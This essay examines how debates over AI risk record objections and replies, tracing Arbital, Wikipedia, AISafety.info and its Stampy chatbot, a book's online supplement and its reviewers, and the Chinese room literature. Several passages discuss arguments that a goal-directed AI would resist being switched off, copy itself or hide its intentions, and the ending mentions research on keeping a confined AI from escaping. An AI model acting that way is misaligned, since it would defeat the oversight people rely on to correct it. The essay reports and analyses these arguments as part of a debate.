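Andreev's own explanation, in *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), is that nearly everyone wanted better debates and explanations but expected somebody else to write them. He took a while to notice this because people were so enthusiastic when he described the site. He didn't blame them, since he wasn't willing to do the writing either, and he compared the problem to gravity.

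Readers of that post thought he had hardly tested the idea. One had asked to contribute and was told there was a waiting list. Another wanted to comment on a page but could only propose a comment for the page's owner to approve. Some pages took up to 30 seconds to load. Andreev accepted that the team had probably been too closed, but said it had approached people who were excited about Arbital and already blogged a lot. If they wouldn't write for it, he doubted that strangers would.

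In a comment on the postmortem, someone the team had invited to write about mathematics in 2016 explained their refusal much better. The writer found answering questions on Math.StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, almost addictive. Each question supplied a topic and showed where the asker was confused, and thanks and upvotes followed quickly. An Arbital page offered none of this. It also had to fit into a sequence, so readers' understanding of it would depend on other people's pages, which the writer hadn't checked and might have wanted to frame differently.

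Other commenters blamed the product plan. One with start-up experience argued that the team's riskiest assumption was that people would write for free, and that it could have tested this by asking people to write before building anything. The same commenter couldn't find a business model. *Why argument structure is important*, by an Arbital user, argues that voting and reputation do little against tribal loyalty unless the site also ties evidence to claims. Yudkowsky replied to the postmortem's critics that he had designed incentives for writers from the start, but the team ran out of time to build them. Andreev estimates that the team finished perhaps 15% of Yudkowsky's full design.

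Arbital is poor evidence about whether Yudkowsky's complete design would have worked, but better evidence about what volunteers do without those incentives. Andreev and the invited writer mostly agree about the volunteers, and Andreev notes that people are least willing to do the extra work when their name isn't attached to it. He also mentions that while Arbital was failing, a rebuilt LessWrong was filling up with long posts that took just as much effort, which counts against general laziness as the explanation. The author of a post can point to it, and readers argue with that author by name, while someone who improves the third paragraph of a shared page gets very little recognition.

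Gwern later argued in *Proposal: Hybridizing Forums/Wikis* that wikis in general have the same problem, because writing an anonymous consensus account of an idea "is not too rewarding". A LessWrong reader suggested to Andreev a remedy, an open-access journal for debates that would ask people for contributions and reward them with academic status. The journal would need solid academic backing, and since journals reward new articles, it would probably encourage people to write entries more than to revise them.

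### Wikipedia had the same problems

Wikipedia's editors also write for readers they never meet, on pages anyone can rewrite, and few outsiders know their names. One commenter on the postmortem observed that the reasons people gave for Arbital's failure would seem to rule out Wikipedia too, if it didn't already exist.

The most informed answer came from one of the first registered users of the Czech Wikipedia, who called it "complete nonsense" that passing visitors write the encyclopedia. The user said that a fairly small group of volunteers writes most of it, and that they get their rewards from one another. Colleagues build on their edits, and they rise through a hierarchy, settle disputes and gain real power over what the public reads. Much of the user's own early work was translating rules and setting up procedures, and the user saw almost no such planning in the postmortem. Andreev broadly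 agreed, but said a colleague with Wikipedia experience had done some of it part-time.

Wikipedia could also attract contributors more easily. It started when there were fewer other places to write, and its rules on sources were lax, so people could begin with whatever they liked. One early contributor began with video games. People who see a wrong population figure want to correct it, and can do so in a minute. Oliver Habryka, who worked briefly at Arbital and now runs LessWrong, adds in his exchange with Gwern that wikis do well on subjects that are already divided into parts. In a video game, each level and enemy can have its own page. Grace divides the argument for AI risk differently from Swoboda and colleagues, so two editors could disagree from the start about which pages to create.

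Monthly visits to Wikipedia fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, according to figures cited in its volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), whose writer doubts that AI summaries are the main reason. If new editors come mostly from readers, the decline is a bad sign for any new wiki.

### The move to LessWrong

By the time Habryka and Gwern were discussing wikis, Arbital's search no longer worked and Habryka described the site as "slowly rotting away". In February 2025 the LessWrong team copied its pages into LessWrong's own wiki. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025) collects 38 of them, which the team ordered with the help of paid test readers. It says that few people had read most of this material, perhaps because the platform never took off.

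*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) lists the features that were carried over. They include claims, in a form similar to a prediction feature LessWrong once had, summaries that appear on hover, and red links to pages nobody has written. Reading paths and prerequisites, the part of the design that gave the programmers the most trouble, survive only on the old pages, and authors can't add them to new ones.

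Lenses mainly served readers with different backgrounds on Arbital, but LessWrong also uses them to show rival versions of a page side by side. Someone who thinks a page is bad can write a new tab without deleting anyone's work, and if enough readers like the new version, it moves to the front. This gives writers something closer to a byline, and it would suit disputed objections well, since a sceptic could write one tab and a defender another. Gwern had warned, though, that wikis with parallel versions nearly always fail because they have too few editors to maintain even one version, and had named Arbital as an example. Soon after the import, a member of the team said that much of the voting behind the rankings had come from two people on the staff.

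One of the imported pages is a reply to people who object that capable AIs won't end up with just any goal, because an AI that wants resources for their own sake will always be better at getting them than one that wants them only as a means. An early reader wanted to dispute parts of the reply, but on clicking the comment button lost sight of the article and got a box for questions and proposed changes. The team agreed that the wording should change. It had made comments less prominent because many of them go out of date. That is reasonable, but in a record of objections, the next objection will appear in the comments.

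There is little evidence of use since then, and most of it is discouraging. Less than five months after the import, a LessWrong user asked in *skunnavakkam's Shortform* (2025) how useful a wiki for alignment would be, since there didn't seem to be one. Another user, Garrett Baker, answered that nearly every article that hadn't come from Arbital was bad. Habryka said that the wiki had not been a priority for quite a while and that very few wikis become the standard reference in their field. He thinks the best reference for most ideas is the essay that introduced them.

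That November, a commenter replied to Barnett and colleagues that Yudkowsky had anticipated their demand for empirical evidence, and below the reply was a link to the LessWrong wiki's page on logical rudeness. So people do cite the wiki, though not always helpfully. In an appeal for donations, Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, reported almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in earlier years, so many people could have come across the wiki. But the wiki wasn't among the site's three biggest programming projects that year, and in the same appeal Lightcone recommended the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for answers to common questions about AI risk.

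### Who checks the old pages

Andreev considered paying writers but decided it wouldn't scale, because a good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, the whole $300,000 would have bought 600 explanations, far too few for a rival to Wikipedia. A record of rebuttals would be much smaller. At ten hours each, a hundred objections would take 1,000 hours and cost $50,000.

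Keeping the entries current is a larger commitment than writing them. If an editor spent two hours on each entry twice a year, looking for new replies and changed facts, that would take 400 hours a year, and within two and a half years the checking would have taken as long as the writing. Without this upkeep, entries go out of date, as Arbital's did. Yudkowsky last updated its page on the shutdown problem on 13 February 2017, long before anyone tested whether language models would act to avoid being shut down. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which argues that making an advanced AI safe takes extra code and testing, dates from 22 February. Copying such pages to a busier site made them easier to find but did not update them.

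Checking also earns less credit than any other work on a wiki. The author of a new tab can collect votes for it, but an editor who spends two hours confirming that an old rebuttal still holds may have nothing to change, which leaves no record of the work. Volunteers will do some checking on subjects they love, as they do on Wikipedia, but checking a list of other people's objections is probably a job for paid staff. AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI risk, pays its editors.

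## Question-and-answer sites and lists of objections

Yudkowsky wrote Arbital's page on the shutdown problem for researchers. Someone wondering for the first time why people can't turn off a dangerous AI needs a shorter page that starts with that question, and AISafety.info has one. Rob Miles, the YouTube educator, started the site to explain existential risk from AI to newcomers and answer their objections. Other people have published lists of objections with replies, and most of these writers also think the risk is real.

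### AISafety.info

The website Stampy's AI Safety Info had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft at its soft launch in the autumn of 2023. A small team of paid editors had worked on them during two three-month fellowships, the second of which offered $2,500 a month for full-time work. Any reader could comment on the Google document for each answer, and the team asked above all for reports of factual or logical errors.

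AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* reported about $100,000 in grants for the fellowships. That is roughly $360 for each answer online at the launch, though volunteers did some of the work and the money also paid for drafts. The team acknowledged that the project could fail because the site might never attract enough readers to justify its cost, the views it presented might be wrong, or it might convince people that AI will be powerful without convincing them that it will be hard to make safe.

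AISafety.info has written answers to common questions and a chatbot, also called Stampy, for the others. According to the site's page *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot first looks for a human-written answer on the site. If there isn't one, it searches a collection of AI safety texts for relevant passages and shows a language model's summary of them, with links to the sources. The site warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up.

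The site didn't always work as described. *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, an unsigned set of notes on sessions from June to early August 2024, describes a visitor who typed "What is instrumental convergence?" and got a machine-written reply, although the site had a human-written one. Another visitor asked whether AI would kill everyone and got an error message. Many visitors scrolled for a moment and left. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer tried a second question.

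The site grew to more than 300 articles but then ran short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal from Stampy's AI Safety Info, describes Stampy as "about to die". The project had cut its monthly spending from about $12,000 to $6,000 and kept only a minimal staff, who still hoped to finish a better chatbot and a video with Miles. The appeal had raised $395 of the $40,000 it sought.

Paid editors were supposed to solve the upkeep problem that volunteers had not solved at Arbital, but they can do so only while somebody pays them. AISafety.info's *Does the importance of AI risk depend on caring about the long-term* is an example of a neglected entry. It says that surveys consistently give better than even odds of general AI before 2060. That may well be true, but Geoffrey Irving forecasts superintelligence far sooner, and a reader of this entry would think the question still being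 debated was whether AGI would take three decades.

### The entry on the off switch

AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* explains instrumental convergence by comparing an AI to a parent. Even a parent who placed no value on their own life would fight off a killer, because a dead parent can't protect their child. An AI with a goal similarly has a reason to avoid being turned off. The article then introduces corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI goes along with human attempts to correct it. According to the article, nobody yet knows how to build this into a goal-directed AI, even in simple cases.

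This is a clear answer to the third of the four claims in the switch-off objection, that the system would not interfere. A footnote mentions that an AI might copy itself or hide its intentions, which bears on whether a working switch exists and whether people would notice the danger in time. The answer doesn't address whether the people in charge would be willing to press the switch. Aguirre starts closer to that problem in *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, arguing before any mention of goals that AI may become so much a part of our lives that we could no more turn it off than we could turn off the internet.

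AISafety.info's editors don't name anyone who thinks the off switch would work, or report how such a person responds to their reply. They use the example of a parent to show that someone can want to stay alive for the sake of something else. The example explains the point well, but Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, who counts machine self-preservation among the fallacies of the risk case, might well see it as another example of that fallacy. The parent already has a goal, and Mueller, who thinks only living things can have purposes, would say that the machine doesn't.

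The best concession to the sceptics is in the last footnote, where the editors say that a calculator is perfectly corrigible and that someone could argue the same of some of today's language models. They think the hard part is making a system that is powerful, goal-directed and corrigible all at once. A defender of tool AI could agree and conclude that nobody should build goal-directed systems. If the editors moved the footnote into the main text and added a link to Karnofsky or Drexler, readers would see that the off-switch question leads to a second dispute, about tools and agents.

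### An online supplement with a page for each chapter

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 with a large online supplement, which MIRI's communications team assembled. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls* that they didn't design the supplement to be read from end to end. Each chapter of the book has a page with answers to common questions and longer discussions, and readers can submit a question if something important is missing. One of these answers, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, includes the example of a screwdriver that plans its way out of the toolbox. The page for Chapter 12, *I Don't Want to Be Alarmist*, addresses the objection that nobody will ever be able to prove a superintelligence safe, so people must accept some risk.

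The arrangement suits someone who has just finished a chapter and isn't convinced. Someone who has an objection but doesn't have the book must guess which chapter it belongs to, unless they find the page through a search engine.

The book's defenders can also refer critics to the supplement. A commenter on a critical review in Transformer wrote that it was hard to address everything in 233 pages, and linked to the front page of the online resources. This left the critic to work out which of the many answers was meant to apply.

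### Did it answer the reviewers?

Some critics did consult the supplement. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, drew on it five times. One of Kraus's objections was that people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in the supplement. They argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone, so methods that worked on the first may fail on the second. They compare relying on those methods to trusting a spacecraft near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

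Kraus answered that this assumes a clean break between the two kinds of AI, and that without a sudden jump in ability the step-by-step approach could remain useful. The supplement had addressed the objection without settling it. Using the supplement still improved Kraus's review, because readers can see that the two sides disagree about whether AI's abilities will jump.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* examined one of the supplement's replies in more depth. The reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, doubted that an AI with many goals would want to take everything. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a single goal is enough, if the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy. The reviewer replied that people stop because one desire gets in the way of another, not because their desires are satisfied. For example,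 the reviewer could kill the mosquitoes in the back yard and would be happy to, except that the pesticide would also kill the butterflies and fireflies.

This seems a good but limited answer to the supplement. One insatiable goal makes an AI want more only when getting more doesn't mean giving up too much of something else it wants. But the mosquitoes survive because the reviewer cares about fireflies. People would be safe in the same way only if the AI cared about something it would lose by getting rid of us, and a commenter pointed out that this isn't a comfortable position.

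The same reviewer couldn't find any argument in the book for why an AI would want to survive, and asked what would be trying to survive. It might be the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, or one running copy. Different copies could have conflicting interests, as identical twins do. Commenters gave the standard reply that almost any goal requires staying on, and one recommended a ten-minute video by Rob Miles. That reply explains why an AI would want to survive, but not what would be trying to survive. The second question matters for the off switch, since a system that cares only about its weights may not mind if somebody shuts down one copy.

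*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, by a more experienced critic, recommends the book to lay readers but calls most of the counterarguments the book answers "really naive and rudimentary". The critic read some of the supplement and thought it somewhat weaker than the book. In the critic's view, the most important objection is that the world will have changed a lot by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. The critic expects that less powerful AIs will have been around for a while, and that researchers will have had practice with AIs that misbehave and may be able to use AIs for safety research.

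The critic admitted, however, that the most thoughtful versions of that last plan had mostly not been published. A commenter thought it too demanding to criticise two authors for not answering unpublished plans. The commenter seems right about those plans, but anyone could have considered the broader point about a changed world, and Kraus made a similar one.

Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, was the harshest about the choice of objections. It lists the five that the book answers when it argues that an AI with strange goals would kill us: the AI might find us useful, trade with us, find some altered kind of human useful, keep us as pets, or not care enough to kill us. Collier thought some of the replies were good, but pointed out that people had raised all five objections by 2008. The review doesn't mention the supplement.

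Collier's main objection was that the book relies on a very fast jump to superintelligence and barely defends the idea. *Contra Collier on IABIED* rebutted this, and Collier replied under it, conceding that the review had used too extreme a version of the claim. But Collier still thought the book's story needs a pretty radical break between the first AGI and the systems before it. Readers of the review in *Asterisk* currently won't see this revised objection. A good record of objections would keep exchanges like this one, because the revised objection is the one to answer.

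None of these four reviewers said the supplement had settled their objection. Readers it satisfied had less reason to write a review, so these reviews are weak evidence of how well it works for the general public.

### Where each list puts an objection

Other writers have published collections of objections that don't accompany a book. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of scepticism about AI risk groups objections under headings such as priorities, technical matters and ethics. An extended version, written with Vemir Ambartsoumean and published in 2023, sorts them by the type of "mistaken thinking" involved. A taxonomy on LessWrong sorts them by the point at which the objector stops accepting the argument for risk. In a 2024 essay, Yoshua Bengio addresses groups of people in turn, such as those who think AGI is many decades away. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja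 Grace helped to found, lists arguments for risk with counterarguments to each.

The heading an objection is listed under affects the reply. Yampolskiy's 2021 survey treats "we can always just turn it off" as a technical objection and answers that computer viruses are already hard to turn off. Swoboda and colleagues put the same objection under the argument that people will have many chances to intervene. That heading raises questions about whether people would notice the danger and act, which the comparison with viruses does little to answer.

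The idea that an AI would keep us as pets also appears in two places. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats it as an objection to the claim that everyone would die. The *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, on a personal wiki, lists it as a variant of the argument that AI won't kill everyone, from which the objector concludes that preparing selfishly makes more sense than working on alignment. The reply that life as a pet would be a catastrophe too doesn't show that everyone would die, but it is a good answer to someone deciding whether the problem is worth working on.

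An entry can also combine replies that depend on the date with replies that don't. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a campaign group's summary of the 2023 survey, begins with the objection that we will have a long time to prepare. It replies that progress has been quick, and that safety research needs ample time even if AGI is distant. The first reply has grown stronger since 2023. The second is as strong now as it was in 2012, but it needs an estimate of how long the research will take, which the entry doesn't give.

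### Lists that assume the objection fails

Most of these lists come from people who already accept the argument for risk. According to a draft scope statement for Stampy's AI Safety Info, the site's content should reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general, and where they disagree, the editors try to represent all the major positions. This rule does not require the editors to represent the views of people who reject the field's starting point.

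The 2023 survey goes furthest in prejudging objections, because it groups them by the mistake each one is supposed to make and has no heading for an objection that might be right. For example, an editor using this system in the spring of 2012 would have had to decide what was wrong with Karnofsky's argument for tool AI before his opponents had said what they thought it was.

A one-sided list also tends to answer the weakest version of an objection, which is usually the shortest and easiest to find. On the objection that people could simply switch a machine off, AISafety.info answers readers who haven't considered that the machine might resist. This leaves out Conitzer, who accepts that most goals give a machine a reason to resist and proposes a different goal. A sceptic who finds only a reply to the beginner's version may reasonably conclude that the other side has no better answer.

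The usual defence of answering simple versions of objections is that beginners do raise them. Gates's interviews with AI researchers are good evidence for this. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* draws on interviews with 22 sceptics in the effective altruism movement, a group with more exposure to the subject than most. Some had well-reasoned arguments, but the interviewer thought others were repeating points that had been convincingly refuted in texts they had never come across. Even the critic who found the book's counterarguments rudimentary conceded that they might suit its audience.

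Some people in AI safety have actively invited such questions. *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [~monthly thread]*, a series of discussions connected with Stampy, was open to newcomers with no previous knowledge, who didn't have to look for an answer before asking. That is sensible if the aim is to teach, because newcomers shouldn't have to read seventy years of argument before asking a basic question, such as whether an AI could just be switched off.

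But the defence covers only the first question. The semi-outsider reviewer began as a newcomer who suspected that talk of extinction served the interests of AI companies, and within one book had questions about weights and copies that the standard replies didn't answer. A list could serve both kinds of reader by giving the simple answer first, then a named sceptic's response to it in two or three sentences with a link. For the off switch, that response might be Mueller's point that an AI would first need its own robots and power supply.

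AISafety.info and 80,000 Hours both collect objections, but readers have to match them to the replies themselves. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* links to a separate document where the site's editors keep reasons why AI safety might matter less than they think. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists critiques by Joe Carlsmith, Will MacAskill, and Barnett and colleagues alongside resources from the book's authors.

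### Who reads the answers, and who asks a chatbot instead

The best figure for AISafety.info's readership is 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, around the time of the soft launch. Steven Kaas, who led the editors, cautioned against inferring much about the longer term from it. A count of visitors can't show whether anyone changed their mind or decided not to repeat an objection. A better test would be to show some people an entry and others an unrelated page, then ask both groups to write down their strongest objection to the argument for risk. If the entry works as a record, the first group should raise fewer objections that the entry answers, whether or not they have become more worried.

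General-purpose chatbots can now do part of the site's job. The merged chatbot reply that Reynolds obtained about unplugging AI covered more of the objection than AISafety.info's entry does. A chatbot can also answer a person's own version of an objection, and then the follow-up. Experiments with people who believe conspiracy theories suggest that conversations tailored to a person's reasons can change their beliefs. But judging by the Stampy recordings, many people won't stay for a second question.

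Stampy's answers are easier to check than unsourced replies because they link to their sources. But Stampy can retrieve only what is in its collection, and a collection of AI safety texts will contain more rebuttals to sceptics than responses from sceptics to those rebuttals. A general chatbot has learned from a wider range of writing and will argue either side on request. But if someone asks only why we can't turn an AI off, it will probably give the standard reply without mentioning who disputes it.

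An opinion writer could now paste a draft into a chatbot and ask whether anyone has answered its main point. With little effort, this might keep many writers from unknowingly repeating old objections, if they thought to ask. It wouldn't help the next person with a better objection, because private conversations don't add anything to a public list. In June 2024 a visitor in São Paulo asked Stampy why a superintelligent AI that badly wanted to fulfil its objective wouldn't just change the objective to something easier. The usual answer is that the AI would judge the change by its current objective and see it as a failure. Whether that holds for systems that learn from rewards is a harder question, and an editor who saw it could have written an entry on it.

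## Philosophy: the Chinese room and the practice of naming replies

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued in talks at several universities that a computer can't understand language merely by running a program, and he kept track of the objections he heard. When he published the argument in 1980, he named six of the objections, noted where he had heard each one, and answered them. Philosophers still use the names, so a student who thinks of one of these objections today can look up Searle's answer and how others responded to it.

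### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for handing back certain symbols in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

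Searle was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. He had in mind a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying. The program could work out that he hadn't eaten it, although the story doesn't mention this. Searle did not object to weak AI, the view that such programs are tools for studying the mind.

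*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, puts the core of the argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle thought that machines could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He allowed that people might one day build another with the same powers, but he claimed that running a program would not be enough to give it those powers.

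### Twenty-seven commentaries

The argument appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes some papers as target articles. After accepting one, the editors circulate a draft to possible commentators. They invite some of these people to write short responses by a deadline, and the journal prints the responses with the author's reply. Searle's article drew 27 commentaries.

He had already answered the objections from his talks in the article itself:

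| Reply | Where Searle met it | Claim | Searle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Berkeley | The man doesn't understand Chinese, but the man, rules and paper together do | He could memorise all of it and still not understand |
| Robot | Yale | A computer with a camera and limbs would understand | To the man inside, the camera's signals would only be more symbols |
| Brain simulator | Berkeley and MIT | A program that copied every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand | A man could copy the firings with water pipes and valves, and neither he nor the pipes would understand |
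| Combination | Berkeley and Stanford | A robot with a simulated brain and human behaviour would understand | We would think so only until we learned that a program explained its behaviour |
| Other minds | Yale | We judge by behaviour that other people understand, so we should judge computers the same way | The question is what understanding is, not how we detect it |
| Many mansions | Berkeley | Future machines may have whatever it is that brains have | That gives up the claim that a program is enough |

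Some commentators named their own replies the same way. William Lycan called his "The functionalist reply (Ohio State)," and Howard Rachlin called his "The behaviorist reply (Stony Brook)."

One drawback of naming replies this way is that Searle, whose argument was under attack, chose which objections got names. According to the Stanford entry, these early replies have had the most attention ever since because he discussed them in the original article. Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested in 1980 that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin thought Searle had still not answered this properly.

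### The systems reply and what came after

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head. The man could then work outdoors and would be the entire system, yet he still wouldn't know which symbol means hamburger. Searle expected someone to say that the man now contained two subsystems, one that understood English and one that understood Chinese. He replied that the Chinese one would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

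John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was unconvinced by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (McCarthy, 1980), a draft from that April, he calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy thought Jekyll would, if the process met certain other conditions for understanding.

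The philosopher David Cole later gave a reason for treating Searle and any Chinese speaker in the room as two people. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you? What did you have for breakfast? What do you think of Mao?" The answers won't give Searle's height, breakfast or opinions. So if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, and his ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence that nobody understands them.

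Cole's argument seems to undercut Searle's evidence, but it isn't evidence that anyone in the room understands Chinese. A defender of Searle could compare the Chinese speaker to a character in a novel, whose height and opinions also differ from the author's.

### How a student finds the history

A student who thinks of the systems reply in a seminar can find all of this within minutes, because the encyclopedia's entry has a section with that name. The entry first sorts the replies by how much they concede to Searle. Some critics grant that the man doesn't understand but think something else does. Others grant that nothing in the room understands but think a different machine could, for example one with a body. The rest grant neither point. Sorting replies this way shows where critics disagree with Searle without presuming that either side is mistaken, so it is a fairer model for a list of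 objections to AI risk than sorting by type of error.

Each entry in the encyclopedia has a named expert author who is responsible for keeping it current, and the editors referee substantial changes. According to a saved copy, the Chinese room entry was first published in March 2004 and substantively revised in April 2014. Cole revised the main text and bibliography in October 2024, according to a notice of the revision. The encyclopedia also keeps old versions, such as the one from March 2004, so anyone can check what the entry contained when it was cited. The current text discusses large language models and records Searle's death in 2025. By contrast, the Routledge Encyclopedia's entry, Van Gulick's *Chinese room argument*, dates from 1998.

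This arrangement partly solves the problem that made Arbital fail, whose volunteers got little credit for improving a shared page. Cole's name is on the entry, and each revision is a publication of sorts. But the arrangement also puts a participant in the dispute in charge of the record. The entry gives Cole's counter-reply several paragraphs, though it reports critics of that line of argument, such as Roger Penrose and Stevan Harnad. The entry has at least one small mistake. According to it, Searle associated the systems reply with Yale, but his draft links the reply to Berkeley, and McCarthy also called it the Berkeley answer.

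Teachers can also assign Searle's paper from anthologies such as *Philosophy of Mind: Contemporary Readings*, so students often meet the argument alongside other work on the mind. *The Mind's I*, edited by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, reprinted the paper immediately followed by a rebuttal. In the rebuttal, the editors misquoted Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper" five times. Any reader could catch this by turning back a few pages, which is a good reason to print an argument next to its rebuttal.

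### Did the record bring agreement?

In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey from autumn 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 67% of the 1,031 who answered the question on the Chinese room accepted or leaned towards the view that it doesn't understand. About 18% thought it does, and the remaining 15% gave another answer.

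These figures don't show that two thirds of philosophers accept Searle's argument. Someone who prefers the robot reply would also say that the room doesn't understand, but would still expect a computer with a body to understand. Functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, was one of Searle's main targets, yet it was still the most popular theory of consciousness in the same survey, with 33%. Bourget and Chalmers also decline to treat majority opinion as a guide to the truth, because they think it unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on the truth.

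The survey also can't show whether forty years of argument brought people closer to agreement, because its 2009 edition didn't ask about the Chinese room. It does suggest that nearly all the philosophers knew the example, since only 122 of them, about one in ten of those who saw the question, skipped it or said they weren't familiar enough with the issue. By contrast, most of Field's AI researchers knew at most the name of instrumental convergence. The comparison is rough, because Bourget and Chalmers chose questions they expected at least half of their philosophers to know. Still, a good name and a good reference entry probably help make an argument known.

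### Why good arguments don't settle things

David Chalmers had already offered an explanation in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). He accepts that philosophers make progress, but claims they have converged far less than mathematicians and natural scientists on true answers to the big questions of their field, such as how the mind relates to the body. He argues that philosophers haven't converged much on any answers to these questions, so they can't have converged much on the true ones.

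The 2009 survey is evidence for the first premise. Across its 30 questions, only the view that the external world exists and we can know about it had more than 80% support. Chalmers also compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900 with the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. He counted around ten of Hilbert's problems as clearly solved and seven as partly solved. None of Russell's had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close.

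Chalmers blames the premises available to philosophers. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations, which hardly anybody denies. A philosophical argument for a surprising conclusion nearly always includes a premise that opponents can give up with little damage to their other views. They find that premise, reject it and refine their position. He calls the result "sophisticated disagreement". The Chinese room is a good example. A functionalist who recognises that Searle's memorising man is a strong objection can give up the assumption that one head holds only one mind, and remain a functionalist.

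Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, replies that philosophers have solved some of the biggest problems, but people don't notice because a new problem on the same topic takes the old one's place. Descartes's argument that thought can't be physical relied on the idea that matter is simply extension in space. Later thinkers held that matter fills space rather than being space, so his argument no longer gives us a reason to think that the mind is separate from matter. Philosophers still argue about consciousness and the physical world, but Stoljar thinks they are arguing about a different problem.

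Stoljar and Chalmers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chalmers grants that arguments eliminate bad versions of a view, and Stoljar grants that the topics are perennial. But Stoljar's way of counting is more useful for keeping a record of objections, since it makes the exact wording matter. By his standard, "AGI is too far away to worry about" is a different objection now than it was in 2012, because the estimates behind it have changed. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, challenges the more basic assumption that ideal progress would bring philosophers into agreement.

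### Philosophers repeat themselves too

In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a Russian story called "The Game". In it, 1,400 mathematics students gather in a stadium, where each does small calculations on binary numbers and passes the result to a neighbour. They do this for four hours, and the next day they learn that together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

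In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis described a giant robot that an army of people operates from inside, and asked whether it could feel pain. Four years later Ned Block imagined the population of China phoning one another in the pattern of a brain's nerve signals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both versions arose "apparently independently" of the Soviet story. Philosophers in America would have had little reason to look for their argument in Soviet fiction, so Davis and Block seem to have repeated the idea without knowing it. Later writers have less excuse for missing the story, because the encyclopedia now lists it among the Chinese room's predecessors and links to an English translation.

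Some writers do check for earlier work. *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) has a footnote naming the only earlier detailed study of the argument's logic that its author knew of. From that one sentence, a reader can learn what is new and where to look if the author has missed something.

Dennett and Searle had read each other closely, yet each thought the other was repeating himself. In June 1982 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Dennett about Searle's review of *The Mind's I*, along with Searle's answer. Dennett complained that the review mostly repeated Searle's 1980 article as if 27 people hadn't responded to it, and that his book with Hofstadter had already refuted virtually all of it. Searle answered that, mistakes aside, Dennett and Hofstadter "have added nothing to objections I have already answered".

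The exchange does show the central disagreement, which is whether anything able to do all of a brain's work in controlling a body would have a mind. Dennett held that it would. Searle pointed out that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed on quite different principles. He accepted that a robot run by a contraption of beer cans could in principle imitate human behaviour exactly, but held that it could still have no mental states.

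Given that concession, the Chinese room doesn't help someone who rejects AI risk arguments because they think only living things can have purposes, as the Internet Governance Project's writer does. If a machine without a mind can do everything a person does, it can also disable its off switch. Even if Searle's argument is sound, it is about whether the machine has a mind, and it gives no reason to expect the machine to be easier to stop.

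Naming and recording the replies hasn't made people tire of the Chinese room, either. By the mid-1990s philosophers and scientists had published well over 100 articles on it. The psychologist Steven Pinker found online discussion of it so pervasive that he took his name off every internet discussion list. Much of what philosophers write also goes unread, and *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) raises the concern that many of them spend years publishing on narrow questions for very few readers.

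### AI risk in the same format

Chalmers tried a version of this format on AI risk. In 2010 he published an article on the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, arguing that human-level AI would probably lead to far more capable AI. In 2012 the journal published more than twenty commentaries on the article, along with his reply. In one commentary, Roman Yampolskiy, who later surveyed objections to AI risk, took up Chalmers's suggestion that people might confine an AI to a simulated world and examined how they could keep it from escaping.

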